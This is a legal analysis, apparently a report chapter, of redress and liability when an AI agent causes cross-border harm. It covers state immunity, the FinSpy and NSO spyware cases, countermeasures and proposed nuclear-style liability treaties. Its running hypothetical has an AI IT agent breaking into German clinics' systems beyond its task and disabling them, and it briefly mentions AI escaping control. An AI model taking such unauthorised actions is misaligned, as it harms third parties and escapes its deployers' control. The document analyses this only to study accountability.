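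**Ireland** could not easily deny that the duty exists, because Moynihan lists it among the states that base a cyber duty on sovereignty. But it had the least reason to suspect anything. The Irish host rented out an ordinary server and may not have known that the customer was running an AI agent. Requiring the host to inspect what its customers do would amount to general monitoring, which the UN experts did not ask for. A better complaint would be that Ireland failed to require basic customer checks, but the host had the firm's details, and better checks would not have stopped the break-in.

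All three governments are in a much weaker position once Germany notifies them, because a government that does nothing can no longer say it didn't know if the same agent enters a second clinic chain's systems a week later. Even the United States accepts, as a matter of policy, that a state with notice of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". Ireland could have the server disconnected, Singapore could order the firm to shut the agent down, and the United States could press the developer to cut off the firm's access to the model. Germany should therefore write to Ireland as soon as the police trace the network address, and to the other two as soon as it learns how they are connected to the agent.

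## How can a victim or an injured state obtain redress from another state?

A letter to a foreign government may get an AI agent stopped, but it doesn't compensate anyone. If that government deployed the agent, or failed in its duty to prevent the harm, the victim can try to sue it in a national court, or the victim's own government can take up the claim. State immunity blocks many such lawsuits, and if the victim's government takes up the claim, there may be no court with the power to hear it.

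### State immunity and injuries on local territory

State immunity generally protects a state from being sued in another state's courts, because states are legally equal and none may judge another. Most countries no longer treat this immunity as absolute. A company can usually sue a foreign state that buys cement and doesn't pay, because buying cement is a commercial act. Policing, defence and other sovereign acts normally remain protected.

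Many countries make a further exception to state immunity for death, injury and property damage on their own territory. American legislators mainly had road accidents in mind, such as an embassy driver running over a pedestrian, but the exception can also cover murder. In *Letelier v. Chile* (1980), an American court accepted a claim over a car bomb that Chilean agents had allegedly planted in Washington.

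That bombing required people in Washington. A foreign ministry's AI agent can do damage in a country where the ministry has no staff at all, and the main rules on immunity treat this situation differently:

| Rule | What must happen on local territory | Must someone acting for the state be there? |
|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, 1976 | The "entire tort", meaning both the harmful act and the injury, according to American courts | In practice, yes |
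| UK State Immunity Act, 1978 | An act or omission that causes death, personal injury or damage to tangible property | No, since a ruling in July 2026 |
| European Convention on State Immunity, 1972 (eight parties) | The facts that caused the injury or damage | Yes |
| UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities, 2004 (not yet in force) | At least part of the act or omission | Yes |

### The same spyware in two courts

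American and British judges have reached opposite results on very similar facts. Both cases concerned FinSpy, a program that copies a computer's files and can switch on its microphone and camera. According to Lawfare, a company based in Britain originally developed it.

The American claimant, who used the name Kidane, was born in Ethiopia and had obtained asylum in the United States. In late 2012 or early 2013 he opened an email attachment at home in Maryland. The attachment allegedly installed FinSpy, which recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. He sued Ethiopia for invasion of privacy and illegal wiretapping.

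The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case. Writing for the court in *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, Henderson (2017) accepted that the infection was completed in Maryland, but held that the tort had not occurred entirely in the United States because the intention to spy, the programming and the sending of the email all took place abroad. She distinguished *Letelier* because the bombers' actions in Washington were unlawful in themselves, regardless of what anyone had done in Chile.

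*Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception* (Hayward, 2017) called the decision a "dramatic, unexplained departure" from earlier cases. Even so, a court in New York followed the same approach in 2019, when it dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the hacking of its computers.

The British case is the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026). Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain, allege that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from abroad, starting in about September 2011. They say they suffered psychiatric injury when they learned of this in 2014. On 27 July 2026 the court ruled by three to two that Bahrain was not immune.

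Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler (2026), who wrote the majority judgment, relied on the wording of the British statute, which requires "an act or omission in the United Kingdom" that causes the injury but does not say that every such act must happen there. The American statute refers to "the" tortious act, which they thought helped explain the American rule. They also held that an act can be carried out by "automated or remote means". If a foreign state's operatives hacked the National Health Service's computers from abroad and patients died, the state would have no immunity. Apart from intent, that example is very close to the clinic case.

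Lord Leggatt, dissenting, argued that people act where they are, so an operative who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the effects appear almost instantly on a screen in London. He cited *El-Khouri*, the extradition ruling in which the same court had held that only the place where the accused physically acted mattered. The majority answered that the extradition statute uses the word "conduct" and requires a court to choose one country.

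The majority has the better argument about remote acts. Under the opposing view, a state would lose its immunity if its agent planted a bomb in London by hand, but keep it if an official abroad planted the same bomb with a drone. Lord Leggatt's objection from international law is stronger. He found no example of a country denying immunity when the foreign agent was outside its territory, and the majority acknowledged that nobody had shown it such a decided case. Other governments may therefore accuse Britain of breaking international law if its courts order a state to pay.

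If nobody told an AI agent to break in, the difference between the two countries could decide the case. The British majority said the natural meaning of "act" covers non-human agency, so the agent's commands on a British server could be the relevant act, provided the law attributes them to the state. In an American case, everything the officials did, from choosing the agent to setting its permissions, would have happened abroad. American law also restores immunity for "discretionary functions", broadly policy choices, and a government might argue that its decision to use AI agents was such a choice.

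The British exception covers psychiatric injury but not purely financial loss, and data may not count as "tangible property" under it. Shehabi and Mohammed must still prove their case, because the court assumed their allegations were true when it decided on immunity. One of their lawyers is a professor at the Blavatnik School of Government, which expects courts in countries with similar statutes, such as Australia, to examine the ruling closely.

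A claimant who won a case against a state might still not be paid, because a separate immunity protects the state's property. The claimant generally can't seize an embassy, military equipment or a central bank's reserves. Property that the state uses for commerce can usually be seized, but the claimant has to find it first.

### WhatsApp against NSO

A private company that supplies a state has much less protection from lawsuits. NSO Group, an Israeli company, licenses the spyware Pegasus to governments. WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019, alleging that NSO had sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign states and so shared the immunity of their officials.

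In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (Forrest, 2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected a private company's claim to immunity based on its work for foreign states. The court explained that the American statute's definition of a foreign state includes government bodies and companies in which a state owns most of the shares, but not private companies that work for a state. So a private AI developer could not claim immunity merely because its customer was a ministry. A developer majority-owned by a foreign government could invoke the statute, though the exception for commercial activity might defeat its claim.

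In December 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable under federal and Californian anti-hacking law and for breaching WhatsApp's terms. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, 2025). That October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471 (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025), exactly nine times the compensation.

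Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but declined to extend the order to Meta's other products, according to Al Jazeera's *US court bars Israeli spyware firm from targeting WhatsApp users* (2025). The order threatened NSO more than the reduced damages did, since the company had argued that the order could "force NSO out of business". Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reported that Hamilton refused to suspend it during the appeal. The appeal covers liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), and the appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

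Enforcing the order has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, relying on an investigator who had linked 23 new accounts to the company. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because doing so could help spyware makers avoid detection. Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

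The ruling on immunity would help the clinics against a private contractor that ran an agent for a foreign ministry. The finding of liability would help them less, because there was no doubt that NSO wanted access. It had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's software and repeatedly redesigned its own to get around security fixes. The owners of the 1,400 phones were not claimants and received no compensation from the case.

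### When the victim's government takes up the claim

In diplomatic protection, a state takes up a claim against another state on behalf of one of its nationals. The victim must normally hold the state's nationality both at the time of the injury and when the state presents the claim. Germany could act for a German clinic company, but generally not for a Turkish patient who lives in Hamburg. The state decides whether to pursue the claim, and may drop it for the sake of good relations.

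The victim must first exhaust local remedies, which means using the courts of the state that allegedly caused the harm, including any appeals. The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make exceptions, for example if those courts offer no realistic prospect of redress, or if the victim had no relevant connection with the state when the injury occurred. The German clinics could rely on the second exception because they never chose to do business with the foreign ministry or enter that state's territory.

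Germany could also base its claim on the violation of its own sovereignty, which would not require exhausting local remedies. But this may not work if it mainly wants money for the clinics. In *ELSI* (1989), the United States claimed that Italy had broken a treaty between them by taking over an American-owned factory. The ICJ applied the exhaustion rule anyway, because the claim was mainly about the alleged harm to the American owners.

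The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states consent. They can agree to send it a particular case, or they may already have accepted its jurisdiction in a treaty. Some states have made a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction over disputes with others that have done the same. Germany made one in 2008, with exceptions for certain military matters, and Ireland has one too. Singapore, China and Russia have none, and the United States withdrew its declaration during the *Nicaragua* case.

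### What a responsible state owes

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state must end a continuing breach and, if the circumstances require it, give assurances that the breach won't happen again. If the breach involves an AI agent, the state might have to shut the agent down, restrict its successors and tell the injured state which systems the agent entered.

The state must also make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation where possible and compensating for any remaining damage. Compensation can include lost profits, so the clinics' lost income might be easier to recover under international law than under German negligence law. The state may also owe an apology or a formal admission of the breach, but it does not owe punitive damages.

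Compensation is harder to obtain when a claim is based on a failure to prevent harm. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the massacre, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Similarly, if Singapore had failed to regulate a private firm, Germany would have to show that proper regulation would have stopped the break-in.

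The Court was less strict in *Congo v. Uganda* (2022). Because Uganda had occupied part of the Congo, the judges required it to prove that particular injuries there did not result from its failure to prevent them. A government has far less control over a software company on its territory than an occupying army has over the area it occupies, so it could reasonably object to bearing the same burden of proof.

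Compensation awarded by the ICJ can be small and slow to arrive. In 1998 Guinea sued the Democratic Republic of the Congo for detaining and expelling a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Diallo, and asked for more than $11 million. In 2012 the Court awarded $95,000. It had earlier refused to consider losses to his companies because they were Congolese. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, but Albania paid nothing until the 1990s.

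### Proof between states

The ICJ has no single standard of proof. It expects more certainty when the accusation is more serious, and in the *Bosnian Genocide* case it required "fully conclusive" evidence. An accidental break-in is a much less serious charge, so Germany would probably face a lower standard.

Even so, technical similarities may not be enough to prove that a state was responsible. In 1988 an American warship hit a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States blamed Iran. American forces had found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched known Iranian mines. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A judge might say the same about evidence that an AI agent's code or servers resembled those of a known government operation.

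The accused state often holds the best evidence, and the ICJ cannot search a ministry for an AI agent's activity log. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes, and the Court declined to demand complete copies. The Court may draw inferences more readily when one state controls the evidence, as it did in *Corfu Channel*, but it also said in that case that the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

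Injured states withhold evidence as well. Their intelligence services may know who ran an agent but refuse to reveal how they know. WhatsApp lost its contempt motion because it made the same choice. In its 2021 position on cyber operations, Germany maintains that a state has no general duty to publish its evidence when it blames another. That makes public accusations easier, but a state would have to show its evidence to persuade a court.

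### Countermeasures and sanctions

An injured state can sometimes use countermeasures to put pressure on the responsible state without going to court. These are acts that would normally break international law, but that the injured state may take to make the responsible state end its breach or repair the harm. For example, Germany could suspend a payment it owed the responsible state under a treaty. Germany could not use force, violate human rights or act purely to punish the other state.

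Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to comply with its obligations, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights. Britain goes further and says a state need not always give prior notice when it responds to a covert cyber operation.

The response must also be proportionate to the injury. When Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river's water for its own power plant. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the ICJ ruled that this was disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken the treaty first. A state must, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume its obligations later, so temporarily blocking a ministry's server is easier to justify than wiping it.

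A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks international law itself, even if it made an honest mistake. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its code contained clues pointing to North Korean hackers, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. Evidence about who is behind an AI agent can be just as misleading even when nobody intends to deceive, because a ministry in one country may run an American model on an Irish server.

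Germany might not have to prove who ran the agent if it accused the state hosting the server of failing to stop it. But if international law doesn't require states to stop cyber operations from their territory, as the United States maintains, Germany's response would be unlawful. In an emergency, for example if the agent were still shutting down hospitals, Germany could plead necessity. This plea doesn't require a wrongdoer, but it applies only if no other means can protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

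Other forms of pressure are lawful even if the target has done nothing wrong. A state may expel diplomats, stop voluntary aid or refuse entry to foreign officials. Many economic sanctions are also lawful, unless they break a trade treaty or another obligation. In July 2020 the EU used its cyber sanctions for the first time, imposing travel bans and asset freezes on six people and freezing the assets of three organisations over operations that included NotPetya. Governments can impose these measures on weaker evidence than a court would require, but asset freezes do not transfer money to victims.

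### If a ministry deployed the agent

Suppose a Singaporean ministry, rather than a private firm, had deployed the IT agent that disabled the German clinics' booking system. The break-in would then be an act of Singapore, and Germany could argue that it violated German sovereignty.

If the patient sued Singapore in a German court, the result would be uncertain. Germany has no immunity statute like Britain's, and Singapore does not belong to the European Convention, so the court would apply customary international law. In 1963 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed a heating firm to sue Iran over unpaid repairs at its embassy. It considered the nature of the activity rather than its diplomatic purpose, and any private customer could have ordered the repairs. Maintaining a ministry's computers is also an ordinary activity, so the patient could argue that immunity doesn't apply. Singapore would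 answer that the computers served its government. Even if the court considered the activity sovereign, the patient could cite a comment Germany made in the 1980s that states should not always have immunity for cross-border harm.

State immunity protects only foreign states, so it would not block a lawsuit against Singapore's government in Singapore. Singaporean law allows people to sue the government for wrongs by its officers. The patient would still have to prove negligence, and the clinics would face the same doubts about recovering lost income as in a claim against a private firm.

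The patient's best defendant is probably still the US developer, which has no immunity and can be liable without fault. The clinics have no product liability claim, so they would gain more from Germany's help.

Germany could not take Singapore to the ICJ without Singapore's consent, but a settlement is realistic because the two governments have good relations and 2.3 million euros is a small sum for either. This is especially so if Singapore can pay without admitting a breach. The United States did not accept legal liability for mistakenly bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but it agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and later $28 million for the building. Germany would have little reason to take countermeasures unless Singapore refused to talk or let the agent continue.

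A hostile government might deny everything and keep the logs secret. Germany could then impose sanctions on the officials it suspected, but the clinics would probably have to bear their own loss.

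## Would an international liability regime close the gaps?

Under current law, the clinics must prove that the Singapore firm was careless, and then find a court whose judgment Singapore will enforce. If Germany takes up their case, it must prove that another state broke international law, and that state may refuse to go to court. A treaty could remove these obstacles, as treaties on satellites and nuclear reactors already do for the damage they cover. Its success for AI agents would depend on who would pay, for which losses and up to what amount, and on whether the most important countries would join.

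### Compensation without a breach of law

In 2006, after almost three decades of work, the International Law Commission completed eight principles on who should bear the loss when a lawful and useful activity does great damage abroad. Under these principles, each state should make the operator of a hazardous activity liable without proof of fault, and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available. Foreign victims should have the same access to the state's courts as local victims.

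If Singapore applied these principles to AI agents, the clinics could sue there without proving carelessness. But the Commission worded them as recommendations, and the UN General Assembly commended them to governments without making them binding. The principles also have the same scope as the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, so it is equally doubtful whether they cover harm that software causes.

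*Duties Owed*, Walton's 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that states already have a binding duty to compensate for serious harm they cause abroad. She applies this duty to state-sponsored cyber attacks that are too mild to count as force or unlawful intervention. In 2014, for example, hackers destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers at Sony Pictures. The United States blamed North Korea and condemned the attack, but did not name any rule of international law that North Korea had broken.

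Under Walton's approach, a state that caused harm would owe compensation even if its act was lawful. It would break international law only if it refused to pay, and only then could the injured state take countermeasures. Liability for a state's own attacks would be "absolute", so its intentions and precautions would not matter. For attacks by private people, the state would be liable only if it had failed to exercise due diligence. Financial loss could count if it was more than trivial, but ordinary spying would be exempt because states have long tolerated it.

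A liability regime would let a government pay compensation without admitting wrongdoing. Walton points out that in 1968 Switzerland accepted liability for the damage after its artillery mistakenly fired shells into Liechtenstein. If a ministry's AI agent had disabled the clinics' booking system, Germany could seek compensation in the same way, without first establishing that the break-in violated its sovereignty.

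The legal basis is weak, though. Several of Walton's precedents are voluntary payments made without admitting any obligation, such as American compensation for damage from nuclear tests, so they are poor evidence that an obligation exists. She acknowledges that the French jurist Alain Pellet finds no such liability in customary law outside environmental matters, and that the British jurist Ian Brownlie called the Commission's project "fundamentally misconceived". Her case for absolute liability also relies partly on the attacks being deliberate and of little benefit to society, and neither is true of routine computer maintenance. In the original clinic case, the deployer is a private firm, so her approach returns to due diligence.

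### The launching state pays

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 imposes liability without a breach, and about 100 states have joined it. If a satellite falls to earth and does damage, the launching state must pay, however careful it was. A launching state is any state that launches the object or procures the launch, or whose territory or facility is used for it. If there are several launching states, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them.

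The procedure is also simpler than ordinary diplomatic protection because nobody has to exhaust local remedies first. Germany could claim for a Turkish patient injured in Germany if Turkey did not. If diplomacy has not settled the claim within a year, either side can have a claims commission set up, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be.

States have made only one formal claim under the Convention. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

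Canada therefore recovered about half of what it asked for, and a fifth of what it had spent, after three years. The Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and Canada argued that contaminated land was damaged property even if nothing had been broken. The settlement left that issue open. A clinic that has to rebuild a system because an AI agent entered it could make a similar argument.

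Applied to AI agents, the launching-state rule would make Singapore, the United States and Ireland all potentially liable to Germany. This would help victims, who would need only one solvent government to pay. But rocket launches are rare, and governments normally license them in advance, whereas a company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon without telling anyone. Ireland might have to pay merely because a company on its territory rented out a server. Ireland would therefore have an incentive to monitor every cloud customer.

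### The reactor operator pays

The nuclear conventions put liability on a company. The two original treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960, mainly for western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to countries worldwide.

Under both conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident no matter who was at fault. Even if a supplier's defective valve caused the accident, victims can claim only from the operator, a rule lawyers call "channelling". The operator can recover the money from the supplier only in narrow circumstances, such as when their contract allows it. The operator remains liable if terrorism caused the accident, but not if war did. Under the updated Paris rules, victims have 30 years to claim for death or injury and ten for other losses.

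The operator must carry insurance or equivalent security. Further layers of money come from governments, under a supplementary convention signed in Brussels. Tran gives these amounts:

| Layer | Who provides the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The operator, normally through insurance | At least €700 million |
| Second | The state where the plant is | €500 million |
| Third | The member states together | €300 million |

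A state may cap its operators' liability at the first amount, though Germany has chosen not to. The three layers total €1.5 billion, far less than the compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, which has exceeded 10 trillion yen, or tens of billions of euros.

Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and under the updated Paris rules that country must choose a single court. The other members must enforce its judgments. This may be the most valuable feature for the clinics, because it would spare them the arguments over jurisdiction and recognition that make their present claim uncertain.

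The nuclear industry accepted strict liability in return for limits on how much it could owe. Tran recounts that American companies were reluctant to build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set such limits. The Act combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. Today American reactor owners must also contribute to a common pool after a serious accident at any plant, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. AI companies built their industry without waiting for such protection, so governments have less to offer them.

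### Which features suit AI agents

Strict liability, meaning liability without fault, suits AI agents well, for much the same reasons as in the national debate. Compulsory insurance would help when the liable company has no assets within the victim's reach, a problem strict liability alone can't solve.

Insurance could also be cheap for ordinary accidents. At the rate assumed earlier, a million agents would cause ten break-ins a year. If each costs as much as the one in the clinic case, the annual bill would be €23 million, or €23 per agent before the insurer's costs and profit. Insurers could charge more for an agent with unrestricted internet access, which would give deployers a reason to limit permissions. Tran notes that insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to offer cover for some losses from AI.

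Including the risk of a catastrophe changes the calculation completely. If those million agents together have a 0.1% chance each year of causing €50 billion in damage, the expected annual cost per agent rises by €50, or by €500 if the chance is 1%. Nobody has the data to say which probability is closer to the truth. A cap on liability would make the risk insurable, because the insurer would know the most it could lose, but taxpayers or victims would have to bear any losses above the cap.

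Channelling liability to a single party is harder to apply to AI agents. There are roughly 400 nuclear power reactors, each with a licensed operator at a fixed address. AI agents have many more deployers, most of which could never obtain €700 million of cover. Tran warns that small companies in poorer countries may be unable to absorb the risk, and describes identifying the right party as "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible".

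Channelling liability to the developer seems workable for models that developers run on their own servers, because the few large developers that other companies rely on already bill customers for usage and could add an insurance charge to the price. But a developer does not set the agent's permissions, and if the treaty protected deployers completely, as the nuclear conventions protect suppliers, deployers would have less reason to be careful. When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria similarly objected that channelling shields negligent parties. An AI treaty could address this by letting the developer recover money from a careless deployer after the victim has been paid.

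With an open-weight model, the developer cannot bill for usage or switch the agent off. The treaty could make whoever runs the model liable, but some operators would be uninsured and others impossible to trace. Motor insurance offers a better precedent here than nuclear power. European countries have guarantee funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and under the "green card" system a victim of a foreign driver can claim from an insurers' bureau at home. An equivalent bureau for AI agents could pay the German clinics and then seek repayment from the Singapore firm or its insurer.

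The treaty would also need a definition of damage that fits software. The Space Liability Convention covers only injury and damage to property. The updated nuclear rules also cover economic loss that results from either, within limits set by national law. Neither definition would clearly cover a business whose staff were locked out of an undamaged system. An AI treaty could list deleted data and interrupted services as damage, and set a minimum loss to exclude trivial claims.

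Some harms would still not belong in such a treaty. Tran mentions algorithmic bias and the slow erosion of culture, which have no clear date, no single cause and no agreed price. If the administrators of a compensation fund had to value these harms, they would spend their time on political disputes. Drafters would do better to leave them to regulation and national law, and start with break-ins, injuries and damaged systems.

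### Proposals for AI

Tran offers the widest survey of possible models but deliberately does not propose a specific institution. The paper sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly someone must respond. Private insurance works best for simple losses with identifiable victims, but markets have largely failed to cover complex, slow harms such as environmental decline. AI can cause every kind of harm in this scheme, so Tran expects a combination of strict liability, pooled funds, liability channelling and risk-sharing between states.

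One of Tran's examples is the no-fault programme set up by COVAX, the Covid-19 vaccine initiative. It compensated people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects, without making them prove that a manufacturer had done anything wrong. This shows that an international body can pay individuals in countries with weak courts. But governments wanted people to take the vaccines for everyone's benefit, so they had a reason to help pay for the injuries. Tran doubts that the public should help pay for harm caused by a commercial technology, except where a government is closely involved, for example by deploying the AI.

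*Treaty-Following AI* proposes preventing harm by designing agents to obey chosen treaties. Such an agent would refuse, for instance, to break into another country's critical infrastructure if a chosen treaty forbade this. States could also clarify, generally or in a particular treaty, that they are responsible for what these agents do. The paper focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private deployers for later, so its proposal would not cover the Singapore firm.

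A stronger clause could make a state responsible for every agent deployed under its jurisdiction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set a precedent by making states responsible for the space activities of private companies. However, attributing the harm to a state would not get the clinics any money unless the treaty also made states liable even when they had breached no obligation, as the Space Liability Convention does. Governments would hesitate to accept both rules for an industry they barely supervise.

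Existing international instruments do much less than a liability regime would. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but it has no rule on which company pays and no compensation fund. The UN's commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting the same year. It helps determine whose act it is when software makes a contract, so it doesn't help clinics that had no contract with anyone involved.

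### The two calls of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It comes closer to addressing cross-border accountability than most international statements on AI. In it, policymakers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

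The Call states an intent but does not specify who should pay or which court should decide, and it creates no fund. It refers only to large-scale damage, so the clinics' loss might be too small to qualify. Its stated aims are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty, and a liability cap might serve the second aim better than the first. None of the four countries in the clinic case (the United States, Germany, Singapore and Ireland) signed the Call. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

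The commitments on incidents could be more useful to victims. The signatories want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which AI escapes control, including between companies and governments. OpenAI signed, and if it kept to this commitment, a country in Australia's position should not have to wait months for a warning. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models within their control. That would help to stop an agent, but not a copy running on someone else's computer.

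At the end of a summit in Barbados two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

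Reports of Guterres's remarks mention no liability rule or compensation. The framework could still help an injured state indirectly. If states agreed on how developers should test agents, even in a non-binding text, Germany could cite that agreement when it accused a government of failing to regulate. But the deadline is ambitious, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor would have to finish the negotiations.

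### Would the important countries join?

Tran sees rivalry between the United States and China as a serious obstacle, because each may prefer to let other countries bear the risks of its AI industry. The American government has also shown little interest in binding rules. In September 2026 President Trump and technology executives reached an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

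Rival states can agree on a liability treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Space Liability Convention during the Cold War, although they were by far the most likely to have to pay. But they could expect few claims, because they launched few objects and those rarely caused damage. A treaty on AI agents would expose American companies to frequent claims, mostly from abroad, so the Senate would need a stronger reason to approve it than it had for the space convention.

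Smaller groups of states could start on their own. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that "middle powers" could make access to their markets conditional on agents meeting certain standards. The EU could similarly require every developer that sells there to carry insurance covering harm to third parties. This would work for large developers with European customers, but not for a company like Clearview AI, which doesn't need the European market.

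Even willing states may not ratify a liability treaty. The Council of Europe adopted a general convention on liability for environmentally dangerous activities in 1993, and it has never taken effect. The 2004 update of the Paris Convention, which contains the €700 million minimum, took almost 18 years to enter into force. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. According to Walton, several European governments reserved the right to claim compensation, but the Soviet Union paid them nothing.

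The treaties that attracted members usually capped industry's liability, sent claims to a single court, or covered a narrow and familiar risk. This suggests that a treaty limited to computer intrusions and physical injury would be more likely to attract members than one covering "AI harm" in general. Developers facing lawsuits in dozens of countries might support such a treaty because it would make their liability more predictable.

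Another objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else pays for the damage. Tran fears that public guarantees would leave the public with the losses while companies kept the profits. The answer is to make the industry fund the system, with companies contributing more if their agents cause more damage. The international fund for oil spills from tankers is already funded by companies that receive oil by sea. A government guarantee would then be needed only for catastrophes, and the state could charge for it as an insurer does.

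Poorer states have a different complaint. If the minimum insurance were as high as under the Paris Convention, it could shut their companies out of the market, and taxpayers in a country with hardly any AI industry might have to help pay for damage caused by American or Chinese models. The Vienna Convention originally gave states more freedom to set their own limits, but low limits can leave foreign victims undercompensated. It would be fairer to vary the required cover with how powerful and widely used an agent is, and to have developers contribute to a compensation fund according to their sales. People in poorer countries might gain the most from such a fund, because suing an American developer is even less realistic for them than for the German clinics.

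### The clinic case under a nuclear-style treaty

Suppose Germany, Singapore, the United States and Ireland have joined a treaty modelled on the nuclear conventions. The treaty makes the company that runs the model liable, which here is the US developer, and counts altered or deleted data as property damage.

| Issue | Present law | Nuclear-style treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient must prove | A defect, or carelessness, and that it caused the injury | That the agent caused the injury |
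| What the clinics must prove | Carelessness, and damage to a protected right | That the agent damaged their system |
| Lost income | Doubtful | Covered if it results from the damage |
| Defendant | The developer, the firm or both | The developer only |
| Court | Several possible, with room for dispute | One court that the treaty identifies |
| Collecting the money | Uncertain in Singapore | The developer's insurer pays |

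The clinics would gain much more than the patient, who already has a fairly good product liability claim against a developer that can afford to pay. Under the treaty, the clinics could recover the 300,000 euros for repairs and the profit they lost while the system was down. The whole claim would fit easily within the first layer of insurance, so no government would have to contribute. But if the agent had locked staff out without changing any data, the clinics might still get nothing for lost income.

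The treaty would have to improve on the nuclear rule about where victims can sue. A reactor accident happens at the plant, so foreign victims normally have to claim in the operator's country. Applied literally to an AI agent, that rule might require the clinics to sue in the United States, where the model ran. Victims would be better off if the treaty gave jurisdiction to the courts of the country where the damage occurred.

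Even with the treaty, the clinics would still have to trace the break-in to this developer's model, and the patient would have to prove that the delay caused the injury. The treaty could help by requiring developers and deployers to keep logs and hand them over to the court.

This version of the treaty would still work if Singapore had refused to join, because the claim is against the American developer. If the United States had refused, the clinics would have to rely on the developer's presence in Europe or on an insurance requirement there. A treaty that made deployers liable instead would depend on the deployer's country joining, and a careless firm could move to one that had not.
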